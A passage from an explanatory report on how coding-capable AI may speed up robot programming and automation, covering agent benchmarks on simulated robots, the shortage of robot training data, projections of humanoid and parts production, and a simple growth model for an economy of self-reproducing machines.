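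Free programming would help most where products change often. Suppose a small manufacturer uses the same cell for five products over its life, and each of the four changes costs $23,000 in programming and, say, $10,000 in new fixtures. The total, including the original cell, is $265,000. Free programming would cut it to $150,000, a saving of 43 percent, compared with 17 percent for a cell that makes one product. Sanneman and colleagues found that robots often pay for themselves only in high-volume production, so cheaper programming could make many smaller jobs worth automating. The Economist reports that Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, has already moved robots from fitting home buttons to installing microchips by changing their code.

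All of this assumes the robot can do the job once someone has programmed it. That is true of spot welding, but nobody knows how to write a reliable program for much of the work people still do by hand.

### Writing robot programs

The most direct use of coding AI in robotics is to write or edit motion programs. In *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation*, Fares and Herbold (2025) tested this with AKE Technologies, a German company that builds production systems. They chose Llama 3.1 70B, which a small firm can run on its own server without sending confidential code elsewhere. They gave it the company's rules and a few examples, had it edit existing RAPID routines, and used a program to check the results against the rules.

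| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Change a setting, such as speed, throughout a routine | About 99% |
| Add a movement to a point near an existing target | About 91%, with several attempts |
| Write a routine that makes the same movement in reverse | 77–83% |

This result is good for a mid-sized model from 2024 using a language with little public code. Firms treat robot programs as trade secrets, so AI developers have far fewer examples to train on than they do for Python. But these were the simplest routines the company had, and the checker examined only the text of each program. About one reversed routine in five had an error, and a wrong movement can drive the arm into a fixture, so an engineer still has to read them all.

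Handling loose objects is harder, since the program also has to find them. In *CaP-X* (2026), 12 models wrote programs for such tasks. The models did worse when they had fewer high-level building blocks supplied by people. That would limit the value of coding AI, because roboticists would have to write the difficult parts first.

Newer models seem to need less of this help. *RLE-Bench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared models on simulated kitchen tasks, first with basic access to the robot and its cameras, then with added tools for recognising objects and planning grasps. Most models improved with the tools, but GPT-6 Astra did well without them and occasionally did worse with them.

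### The robot-dog experiments

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how far coding skill helps with a physical robot. In August 2025, Anthropic randomly split eight employees, none of them roboticists, into two teams. Each team had a day to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball, and only one team could use Claude. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

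Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. The other team read incorrect information online, gave up on the easiest connection method, and made progress only after the organisers gave them a hint. Claude's team made mistakes too. They told their robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to catch it.

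Two teams are too few to measure how much Claude helped. The comparison may also overstate the benefit, because the participants used Claude every day at work and the second team suddenly had to do without it.

The follow-up had no human programmers. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the programming tasks in three trials. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first instruction and approved the commands.

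| Who did the work | Four tasks that both teams finished | Five tasks that Claude's team finished |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude, 2025 | 361 minutes | Did not finish |
| Team with Claude, 2025 | 181 minutes | 264 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, 2026 | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 12 minutes 7 seconds |

Less than a year earlier, Claude Opus 4.1 could not connect to the robot by itself. The speed-up would be smaller relative to professional roboticists, but connecting unfamiliar hardware is a large part of integrators' work.

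Claude still failed to fetch the ball. It could bring the robot up behind the ball, but it couldn't correct the robot's movements well enough to push the ball back. Neither human team had managed to program this, though a researcher with more robotics experience later did. The robot's built-in software handled walking, so Claude never had to control its legs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI can speed up integration, but only weak evidence about skilled movement.

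### Directing a robot step by step

A general-purpose model can also control a robot more directly, by looking at the camera images and choosing the next movement. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let eight coding agents choose whether to do this, write a control program, or train a separate model for the task. Its core set has 456 hard tasks on simulated robots, such as assembling a fan or putting groceries in a fridge.

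Using only the robot's sensors, GPT-6 Astra solved 34 percent of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 25 percent and Google's Gemini 4 Argon solved 24 percent. The researchers had removed tasks that a weaker model could solve, so these scores understate how well the agents would do on ordinary tasks.

The agents did much better when they could use the simulator freely. On 391 tasks that Wang and colleagues ran both ways, GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 30 to 77 percent. To find out why, they ran the model again with only some of the advantages that free use gave it.

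| What GPT-6 Astra had | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| The robot's sensors | 28% |
| Sensors and the exact state of every object | 45% |
| Sensors and unlimited restarts | 53% |
| Sensors, exact state and restarts | 68% |
| Full access to the simulator | 77% |

Restarts helped more than perfect information. This fits the earlier explanation that coding came first because a programmer can undo a mistake and try again, while a robot can't undo dropping a glass.

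Without simulator access, failure rates rose most for precise work. Across the eight agents, the failure rate rose from 34 to 80 percent for assembling parts, but only from 23 to 35 percent for placing objects. In one attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to fit a fan's front guard at an angle of 36 to 39 degrees, although it would fit only within 5 degrees, and then pushed until the whole fan moved.

Better vision may not be enough to fix this. Wang and colleagues looked at 91 tasks that GPT-6 Astra had failed at a step requiring precision. It solved 19 percent of them on a plain second attempt, 21 percent when given the exact position of every object, and 36 percent with restarts. Agents apparently need practice at making contact, even when they are given exact positions.

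Speed is another limit. The simulated world normally paused while an agent was thinking. On 54 tasks also run without pauses, GPT-6 Astra's successes fell from 23 to 17 and Claude Opus 5.5's from 10 to 4. In these runs the agents almost always wrote a program to control the robot, presumably because they were too slow to choose each movement in time.

### Training robots in simulation

Coding agents can compensate for their slowness by using reinforcement learning to train a smaller, faster model in a simulator. A reward function scores each of the simulated robot's attempts. For a walking robot, it might award points for distance and deduct them for falling. Both the simulator and the reward function are programs, and language models wrote reward functions in earlier systems such as Eureka and Text2Reward.

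*Embodied First Exam* gives an idea of the benefit with a simulated soccer match in which each agent controlled two humanoid robots joint by joint. In one version, agents had a graphics processor, reinforcement learning software and an example of how to train. They trained a model in 10 of 12 attempts, and three of those attempts won. In the other version, they wrote the walking movements by hand and won none of 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra won 10–8 with training and lost 3–13 without it. These results come from a single game, and the training example may have helped as much as the hardware.

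*RLE-Bench* tests whether agents can do the wider job of a robot-learning engineer. In one group of tasks, agents had four hours to improve the training of a model that controls a robot arm. In 29 of 36 sessions, the final version did better than the first one they tested. Scores stayed within five points of the practice scores if the final test resembled the practice tasks. When Ma and colleagues added disturbances the agents had never seen, scores fell by 19 points on one set of tasks and 41 on another.

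A factory has many such disturbances, from changing light to a worn gripper. The results suggest that AI will quickly improve whatever a simulator measures, while the simulator's errors remain. Coding AI might write more accurate simulators, but engineers will still need measurements of how real cables bend and real parts stick.

The agents were worse at designing hardware. Ma and colleagues asked them to design a wheeled base that could carry several kinds of robot arm. Most designs passed the basic structural checks, but all nine models scored zero for the stability of a stationary robot with the arm that least suited their design. Better code does little for a robot that tips over, because such a robot needs a wider or heavier base.

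### Models that turn images into movement

Most new general-purpose robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. According to Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, the approach became popular with Google's RT-2 in July 2023. Google took a model that already understood text and pictures and trained it to produce robot actions as well. In one demonstration, a robot moved a Coke can to a photo of Taylor Swift, although she did not appear in its robot training data.

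The robot learned about the singer from the internet, but it had to learn to grasp the can from robot data. A language model's general knowledge therefore transfers to robots much more easily than physical skill does.

Some evidence now suggests that physical skills can transfer between robots. Physical Intelligence, a start-up, reported that its π0.7 model folded clothes with two industrial arms. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026), the model had learned folding from data on much smaller, hobby-grade robots, and its training data for the industrial arms covered only other tasks. This is the company's own demonstration, and folding tolerates small errors. But if such transfer works widely, companies could collect data on cheap robots and use it to train models that control expensive ones.

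Other companies can now build on these models. On 13 October 2026, Physical Intelligence and its competitor Generalist each opened a waiting list for access to their best models, and Google had offered a similar list for more than a year, according to Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal*. Physical Intelligence's customers upload examples of a task, and the company adapts the model to them on its own computers, then sends the robot its movements over a network. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) explains that customers previously needed their own computing and data systems to do this.

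The service takes over much of the programming, and the remaining work is mostly physical. *AIの土台を作る企業、現場で育てる企業* (中村, 2026) describes two users: Weave Robotics, which folds clothes at a laundry in San Francisco, and Ultra, which packs warehouse orders. Such companies still have to connect the robot, test it on site and deal with its failures. If it often fails to pick up a shirt, they may need to record more demonstrations of that movement.

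Commercial results are modest so far. Physical Intelligence had no revenue in late October, when it was in talks at a valuation of about $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*). The valuation mainly reflects what investors expect the models to do later.

### The shortage of robot data

AI developers trained language models on text that people had already written. There is no comparable record of touch and force. A video of someone tightening a bolt shows the hand moving, but not how hard it pushes or when the thread begins to catch.

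Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes this as a 100,000-year data gap. A person would need roughly that long to read the text used to train a large language model, and no comparable dataset exists for robots. One way to collect robot data is teleoperation, where a person steers the robot through a task, so an hour of work produces at most an hour of data. Collecting 100,000 years of data in one year would take 100,000 robots running day and night, with more than 400,000 operators working 40-hour weeks.

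This comparison is loose. A second of video and force readings contains far more information than the few words a person reads in that time, though much of it is repetitive. Robot models also start with knowledge from the internet, so they may need much less data than language models did. The clothes-folding result suggests the same.

Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough for paid work, and then learning from what they do there. A robot that sorts parcels earns money while it records thousands of grasps a day. If Goldberg is right, progress depends partly on how many robots companies can put to work, and will be fastest in tasks that robots can nearly do already. Coding AI can help with the engineering that gets the first robots into use, but it can't supply the missing data.

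Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, has a different objection. The human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and he argues that today's methods don't try to reproduce what those receptors sense. On this view, no amount of video training will make humanoid robots dexterous. They would need better touch sensors and a way to record what people feel as they work.

### Whether robots need human-like hands

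According to an analysis of how AI could automate heavy industry, most industrial tasks don't need a humanlike hand. People with numb fingertips become clumsy, but they can still hold a full glass by watching what they do. People also farm, weld and work in construction using a split hook, a prosthesis with two rigid fingers and almost no sense of touch.

Factories can also remove the need for dexterity. An engineer can mount a screwdriver directly on a robot, so the robot doesn't need a hand to hold it. The robot can then detect a crooked screw from the resistance as the screw turns. Companies could design new equipment so that parts slide into place along guide pins and connectors click together.

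This is a good answer to Brooks for factories but a weaker one to Goldberg, because a welder with a hook still has a human brain, which quickly learns what the hook can do. The analysis assumes an AI that can do nearly all remote work and would learn to operate a machine much as a person does. Today's agents, which push a crooked fan guard until the fan moves, aren't at that level.

Teleoperation helps separate the limits of a robot's body from those of its software. If a person can do a task by steering the robot, the body is good enough for that task. A remote operator has used the home robot NEO to load a dishwasher and fold laundry, so the hardware can manage light housework, if slowly. There are few such demonstrations of heavy work or work with power tools.

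Some tasks remain difficult even on the optimistic view. Cables are hard to route because they bend unpredictably, and people still assemble most of the wiring for cars by hand. Loosening a bolt behind a panel is also hard, because the worker can't see the bolt and has to work by touch.

### How much industrial work is manual

The same analysis estimates how much manual work an industrial economy would need if it had to build and maintain its own machines. It starts from US input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and replaces the workers with robots and computer chips. Construction, machinery, electrical equipment and computers dominate this economy. Restaurants, schools and hospitals almost disappear, because robots don't need them.

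The analysis then divides each remaining occupation into the work activities listed in O\*NET and sorts them by what it would take to automate them. Manual work is 33 percent of the total. Of that, half is in factories, 32 percent is outdoor or field work, and 18 percent is maintenance and repair. The table gives each as a share of all the work.

| Kind of work | Share of all work |
|---|---|
| Remote work, and work no longer needed | Just over half |
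| Operating vehicles and machines | 6% |
| Inspecting things and reading instruments | 8% |
| Manual work in factories | About 17% |
| Manual work in the field | About 11% |
| Manual maintenance and repair | About 6% |

The manual share is probably too low. The analysis weights each activity by how many people do it, not by how many hours they spend on it. If a welder's job description lists three kinds of record-keeping and one kind of welding, three quarters of the job counts as paperwork, even if the welder welds all day. Barnett classified tasks across the whole US economy and found only 34 percent to be remote. Heavy industry should have a smaller share than that, although the figure of just over half also includes work that nobody would need to do.

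Sorting the activities also requires judgment. Checking a part for cracks could count as perception or as manual work, depending on whether someone has to pick up the part and turn it. The boundaries between the three groups of manual jobs are approximate too, because factory workers repair their own machines and maintenance workers do a lot of routine servicing.

Suppose the 33 percent estimate for manual work is correct, AI does everything else, and all the workers it frees move into manual jobs. Three times as many people would be available for manual work, so output could roughly triple before a shortage of manual workers stopped further growth. If the true share is 50 percent, output could only double before reaching the same limit.

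### Which physical work comes first

Coding AI should first affect physical work in factories that already use robots. Robots need little new physical skill to weld, load machines or stack boxes, and cheaper programming would make these tasks worth automating for smaller batches. Its effects on inspection should come at about the same time, since much of that work needs only cameras and software. Even these uses face obstacles besides code. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey of the research, lists the cost of the whole system and the lack of common integration standards among the barriers.

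Driving and machine operation are also much further along in automation than most manual work. Waymo's robotaxis run in more than ten US cities, and mines use driverless trucks. Waymo has to map each new city and adapt its software to it. Coding AI may therefore speed up its expansion, but the company will still need to test the cars on real streets.

Packing, sorting and laundry probably come next. The objects vary, but mistakes do little harm, and every working robot can supply data for the next version. Assembly will take longer because it requires more precision, except where companies redesign their products to suit robots.

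Construction requires less precise movements than assembly, which makes it easier to automate, but weather and uneven ground make each site different. Maintenance and repair look hardest. A repair robot has to reach a fault in a cramped space, work out what is wrong and sometimes do the job by feel. Replacing a whole module and repairing it on a workbench would make this easier, but much existing equipment was built for human hands.

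Coding skill should speed up automation considerably where integration is the main obstacle. Programming that takes specialists weeks might take an agent hours, judging by how much faster Claude was than the human teams with the robot dog. Coding skill should help much less where robots lack physical skill, because faster programming doesn't make a gripper more sensitive or produce force data. Someone still has to run the robots, watch them fail and collect the data.

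Accurate simulators could make the shortage of robot data matter much less. If agents that had practised only in simulation began assembling unfamiliar products on real robots at the first attempt, assembly could follow coding within a few years. Robots could also spread to new jobs almost as fast as companies could buy them if the number of demonstrations that Physical Intelligence's customers need for each new task fell from thousands to a handful. If that number stayed high, collecting data would delay each new use of robots, even if AI could program perfectly.

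## How fast robots and factories can be built

If AI learned tomorrow to control robots as well as people control their hands, there would be few robots for it to control. Factories have about 5 million industrial arms, some of which could do more with better software, but manufacturers have probably shipped fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total. Building a million robots requires motors, gears and factories to assemble them, so it would take longer than getting a new program running on a million computers, which can happen within days.

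*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates how long it would take to scale up robot production. It assumes that people run the factories throughout, so it doesn't account for robots building other robots.

### Robot production in 2025 and 2026

The first two columns of figures are Denain and Rivière's, and the last converts their doubling times into yearly growth.

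| Type of robot | Built in 2025 | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 4-fold |
| Quadrupeds (robot dogs) | 81,000 | 10 months | 2.3-fold |
| Industrial arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 9% |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months | 22% |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 29% |

Robot arms are the type of robot that factories use most, and their production is growing slowest. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* gives a slightly higher count, with more than 600,000 installations in 2025. The federation expects 806,000 in 2029. At that rate, annual installations would double in about nine years.

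If the humanoid trend continued, production would reach about 75 million robots a year by 2031, but Denain and Rivière don't trust that projection. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. In addition, most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity, and that demand could run out long before it reached millions of robots. Quadrupeds are a better guide because customers use them for inspection and security, and Chinese makers have cut the entry price to about $1,600.

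At a doubling every six months, humanoid production would reach 64,000 in 2026. The actual number depends on who is counting.

| Count | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Forecast for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint Research, worldwide | 16,000 | 22,000 | Over 50,000 |
| IT Home, worldwide | – | 19,100 | 60,000 |
| Chinese industry group, China only | – | Over 40,000 | – |

The first row combines Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* with a later update from Counterpoint Research (2026). TechNode (2026) relayed the IT Home count. The much higher Chinese figure comes from *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* by 廖 (2026), who notes that the industry group did not disclose its method. The counts may differ partly because some cover robots built and others cover robots shipped or sold. But the Chinese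 company Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked 5,215 as sales, which suggests that this effect is small. Definitions could matter more, since only some counts include two-armed machines on wheels.

Counterpoint's count is the most useful for following the trend because it also covers the third quarter. Manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids that quarter, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). If fourth-quarter shipments only match the third quarter's, the year's total will be about 54,000, and the doubling time will have lengthened from six months to about seven.

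Growth has varied among manufacturers. AGIBOT (2026), the largest, built its second 5,000 robots in the three months to March. It then took until September to build another 10,000, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), so its pace barely changed. Based on Counterpoint's market shares, about half of the third-quarter increase came from one competitor, UBTECH, helped by a new series of robots for reception desks and guided tours.

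Few of these robots do factory work. In the first half of the year, more than 60 percent went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data, 13 percent to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehouses and logistics. IT Home puts industrial and commercial uses above 70 percent, perhaps because it counts robots rented out for shows as commercial. In December, Counterpoint's analysts still described factory and warehouse projects as proofs of concept.

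Demand, rather than factory capacity, currently limits how many humanoid robots are built. UBTECH sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025 and ended the year with the capacity to build more than 6,000 a year. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts about 510,000 humanoids a year by 2030, which is best read as a forecast of demand if robots improve gradually. If robots suddenly became much more capable, demand would no longer be the limit.

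### Lessons from wartime production

Denain and Rivière estimated what would happen after such a leap by looking at cases in which demand for a complicated product suddenly surged. A multiplier of 2 means production doubled in a year. The last column shows the multiplier after the surge divided by the one before it.

| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
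| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière multiply the current growth rate of each type of robot by 1.4 to 2.2, the range of the most comparable cases, which excludes rubber at the top and drones at the bottom. Quadruped production grows 2.3-fold a year, so a surge would raise this to between 3.2-fold and 5-fold, a doubling every five to seven months. For arms, wheeled robots and drones, they get doubling times of 10 to 16 months. The same calculation for arms alone gives 9.5 to 20 months.

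For humanoids, they assume that the doubling time lengthens to nine months by the end of 2027, when production reaches 200,000 a year. That looks realistic, because third-quarter production was already running at 64,000 a year, and doubling every ten months would be enough to reach 200,000 by then. If demand then surges, production grows 3.5-fold to 5.5-fold a year, reaching roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year after three years.

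The upper end is hard to believe because growth of 5.5-fold a year would be faster than in any of the wartime cases, including synthetic rubber, which started from almost nothing. Most of the products in the table were growing slowly before the surge and could draw on idle car factories or workshops. Only American tanks were already growing fast, and their ratio was 1.7.

War also gave governments unusual powers. In the United States, the War Production Board, which directed the country's war industry, could ration metals, requisition supplies and restrict civilian production. Even with these powers, the country entered the war in December 1941 and largely overcame its shortages of materials and plants only in 1944, according to the Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945). Components had been a problem for at least half of 1943, and by 1944 labour was the scarcest resource.

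Building robots would take a much smaller share of the economy than munitions did in World War II. American munitions production in 1944 was worth $61.3 billion, or 31 percent of US output. Ten million humanoids at $20,000 each would cost $200 billion, less than 1 percent of US output today. Private investors could pay for that without a wartime mobilization if each robot did the work of at least one person.

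### Building the factories

Installing and testing the production line in a new robot factory is harder than constructing the building. Tesla's car factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic for robot factories in China if money is not a constraint, although 10 to 12 is more usual. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more.

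Western companies can save time by converting car factories. Ford took eight to ten months to switch a plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles. In California, Tesla removed its Model S and Model X production lines in 46 days to make room for its Optimus humanoid robot, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026).

The Optimus line also shows how much work can remain after the machines are installed. Owens (2026) reports in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* that Tesla has installed most of a line designed to make a million robots a year and has started early production. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, expects reaching full speed to take "a year, maybe longer". The company still has to sort out about 10,000 parts, and Musk has often missed past production targets. So a converted factory might start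 producing within ten months of the decision to convert it, then take another year or more to produce at scale.

Denain and Rivière use RoboFab, Agility Robotics' humanoid factory in Oregon, to estimate how much floor space humanoid production needs. RoboFab covers 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000 robots a year. They assume it will reach 60 percent of that target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot, which is close to the 0.1 vehicles per square foot of a car plant. At this density, building 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, the equivalent of 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

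RoboFab currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, so the similarity to car plants is better evidence for the estimate. The staffing estimate is weaker. Denain and Rivière expect the 20 factories to need 40,000 to 120,000 workers, based on battery and car factories. But RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and with the same number of workers per unit of floor space, the 20 factories would need almost 800,000. Large factories use labour more efficiently than small ones, but probably not by enough to close the whole gap. Even 800,000 workers would be only about 6 percent of the American manufacturing workforce, so hiring them would be slow and expensive but not impossible.

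### Precision reducers and other parts

Most robot parts are plentiful. The world makes 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1 percent of them. The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, the gears between a motor and a joint. They trade the motor's speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy arm. A humanoid contains 20 to 40 reducers.

Denain and Rivière divided the world's yearly output of each part by the number that one humanoid needs.

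| Part | Humanoids a year that today's output could supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers, for thighs and other joints under heavy load | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers, for wrists and fingers | 1 million |
| Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

Factories make about 3 million planetary reducers a year. A humanoid robot needs six, so that is enough for at most about 500,000 humanoids a year, and fewer in practice because other machines, including industrial arms, need reducers too.

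More complex hands could further lower the number of humanoids that today's reducer output can supply. The estimates are for a fairly cheap robot with simple hands, whereas Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators, or powered joints, in each hand. Denain and Rivière say that a general move towards such hands could triple the number of reducers per robot. If the need for every type of reducer tripled, today's output would be enough for only about 170,000 humanoids a year. But simple grippers can do many warehouse jobs, so the first few million robots may not need complex hands.

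Reducers are much easier to make than chips. Manufacturers have to work to within micrometres, not nanometres, and don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under existing plans. They think that after a surge in demand it could grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

The list of parts may still miss something. Musk has named the supply of rare-earth magnets from China as a constraint on Optimus. The magnets go into the motors, and a count of world production doesn't capture the risk that a government will restrict their export.

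### Robot production at the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière combine the limits on factories and parts in a scenario where demand surges at the end of 2027. Companies spend much of 2028 building capacity, which leaves about two years of fast growth in humanoids and quadrupeds. The table gives annual production rates at the end of 2030.

| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible | High end |
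|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

These humanoid figures are lower than the 10 to 30 million that the wartime cases suggested, and they deserve more weight because they account for particular parts and factories. They also require slower growth. To go from 200,000 a year to between 1.5 and 3 million in three years, production has to double every 9 to 12 months, more slowly than it does now. To reach 5 to 10 million, it has to double about every six to eight months, so manufacturers would need to roughly maintain 2026's growth rate while building about a hundred times as many robots.

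If the surge came in early 2027 instead, production would start from a smaller base, perhaps 70,000 to 80,000 humanoids a year. Companies would start a year earlier, but without more than one doubling of production that the scenario assumes happens before the surge. Each year by which the breakthrough in robot control came sooner would therefore bring the date forward by less than a year.

### From 10 million robots a year to a billion

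An industry that built 10 million robots a year would be large, but its yearly output would be small compared with the human workforce. American factories alone employ almost 13 million people, and billions of people worldwide do physical work. Suppose production starts at 10 million robots a year and doubles annually.

| Year | Robots built that year | Total built |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | 10 million |
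| 2 | 20 million | 30 million |
| 3 | 40 million | 70 million |
| 4 | 80 million | 150 million |
| 5 | 160 million | 310 million |
| 6 | 320 million | 630 million |
| 7 | 640 million | 1.27 billion |

The total passes a billion in the seventh year. If the first year is 2031, the seventh is 2037, about ten years after the surge in demand. Reaching a billion would take five years if production doubled every six months, and 11 if it doubled every two years.

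While production is growing, how long each robot lasts makes little difference, because most robots are new. If every robot wore out after three years, 1.12 billion would still be working at the end of the seventh year. Once production stopped growing, short lifespans would matter a great deal, because a billion robots that last three years need 333 million replacements a year.

Keeping up the doubling is the hard part. In the seventh year, manufacturers would need about 1,300 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, and 1,300 times today's output of planetary reducers, unless designs changed.

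The writer Benjamin Todd is more optimistic in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025). He argues that the world could be making a billion robots a year within five years by converting car factories and other industrial plants. He assumes that each doubling of production cuts costs by 20 percent, as happened with solar panels. Ten doublings would then reduce the cost of a $100,000 humanoid to about $11,000. A billion of those would cost $11 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of world output. Spending that much is conceivable if each robot can replace a worker.

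Todd's case for the car industry is based on the amount of material it handles. The world makes about 90 million cars and trucks a year. A car weighs about as much as 25 humanoids, so the same tonnage would make more than 2 billion robots. But Denain and Rivière's estimate of floor space implies that a converted car plant would make about as many robots as it made cars, so converting every car plant would yield around 90 million robots a year, less than a tenth of Todd's figure.

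Tesla's factory in California will be a good test of Todd's claim about floor space. Tesla removed car lines with a stated capacity of 100,000 vehicles a year and plans to replace them with lines for a million robots. If it succeeds, robots need about a tenth of the space that cars do, and the world's car plants could make about 900 million robots a year. Todd would then be right about floor space, but suppliers would still have to increase their output of reducers about 2,000-fold within five years. No wartime industry grew that much in five years, so Denain and Rivière's range is the safer one for 2030.

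### Chip plants

Robots need chips to run the models that control them, and chip factories are among the slowest things to build. According to Focus Taiwan, TSMC head C. C. Wei says a plant takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach mass production. Wei was answering a question about Elon Musk's plan to make chips for Tesla's cars and robots, and added that there are "no shortcuts", according to SemiWiki. A plant ordered at the end of 2027 would therefore reach mass production between the end of 2030 and the end of 2032. Tesla has a head start because it is already building a chip plant in Austin and plans to begin commissioning equipment there in 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026).

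The first several million robots could probably use chips from existing plants. If each robot needs one large processor and a silicon wafer yields 100 of them, 10 million robots need 100,000 wafers. TSMC can process about 17 million wafers a year, although only some of its plants can make the most advanced chips. Making a billion robots a year would require 10 million wafers a year, and companies would have to build many new plants before then. Robot makers would also compete for chips with data centre owners, who can pay a great deal.

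### Electricity and batteries

A humanoid that draws 500 watts uses about as much electricity as a desktop computer under load. Ten million of them running continuously would need 5 gigawatts, the output of about five large nuclear reactors. A billion would need 500 gigawatts, or about a seventh of the electricity the world now uses.

New power stations and grid connections take longer to complete than robot factories. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the typical American power project completed in 2023 took almost five years to go from requesting a grid connection to operating commercially. In 2023, the International Energy Agency estimated that planning, approving and building new grid infrastructure takes 5 to 15 years. Robots can recharge at night or wherever there is spare capacity, but a cluster of new factories can't easily shift its power use in the same way. A company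 that can build a plant in nine months may therefore have to wait for a grid connection before opening it.

Batteries limit robot production less. Tesla says battery supply limits how many vehicles it can make, but one car battery holds as much energy as about 35 humanoid batteries, assuming 2 kilowatt-hours per robot. Ten million humanoids would use about 1 percent of the 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries that factories make each year, and a billion would use all of that output.

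### How long existing equipment lasts

Firms also own machines that still work. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis assumes in its capital statistics that metalworking machinery lasts about 16 years and factory buildings about 31. The International Federation of Robotics assumes 12 years for an industrial robot when it calculates how many are in use. These are accounting conventions, and many machines run longer.

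If machinery lasted 16 years and firms replaced it only when it wore out, they would replace about 6 percent of it a year and less than a third in five years. But a firm can also scrap a machine that still works. Suppose a metal press costs $70,000 a year to run, mostly for its operator, and buying another like it would add $15,000 a year. The firm has already paid for the old press, so it leaves out the $15,000 and compares the $70,000 with the full yearly cost of an automated press, including its purchase.

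- If the automated press costs $60,000 a year, the firm should replace the old press now.
- If it costs $80,000, the firm should wait until the old press wears out, because a new press of the old kind would cost $85,000.
- If it costs $90,000, the firm should keep using operators.

The service life of existing equipment therefore delays automation most when the savings are moderate. If robots were very cheap, firms would scrap that equipment early, and factories would have to supply many years' worth of replacements at once.

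Humanoids could avoid much of this delay, because they can in principle work the controls of a machine designed for people. The firm could keep its press and automate only the operator's work. This is a good reason to build humanoids, even though a purpose-built machine is usually faster and cheaper for any single job. New factories would need them less, because engineers can design the equipment for automation from the start.

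## How fast an economy of self-reproducing machines could grow

The production estimates above assume that people run the factories. A workshop with ten presses and ten operators gains little from ten more presses. A whole economy faces the same limit because it can build a press in months but needs about twenty years to raise an operator. The limit would disappear if machines could do everything needed to make more machines, from mining the ore to installing the finished press. Output could then keep doubling without new inventions, and the pace would depend on how quickly the machines reproduce.

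### An economy with one good

The simplest case has a single good that serves as both material and equipment. If the economy reinvests everything it can, its growth rate is:

g = (1−a)/k − d

Here a is the share of output that production uses up as materials, k is the equipment needed per unit of yearly output, and d is the fraction of equipment that wears out each year.

Suppose materials use up half of output (a = 0.5), each dollar of annual output requires 60 cents of equipment (k = 0.6), and 8 percent of equipment wears out each year (d = 0.08). An economy with $60 billion of equipment then produces $100 billion of goods a year. Materials take $50 billion and replacing worn-out equipment takes $4.8 billion, which leaves $45.2 billion for new equipment. The stock of equipment therefore grows at a rate of 75 percent a year. Because new equipment immediately starts producing more equipment,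 output doubles in about 11 months.

If people consume half of the $45.2 billion surplus, growth falls to 38 percent a year and output doubles every 22 months. Running the equipment for twice as many hours halves k to 0.3, and output then doubles in about five months if people reinvest the whole surplus.

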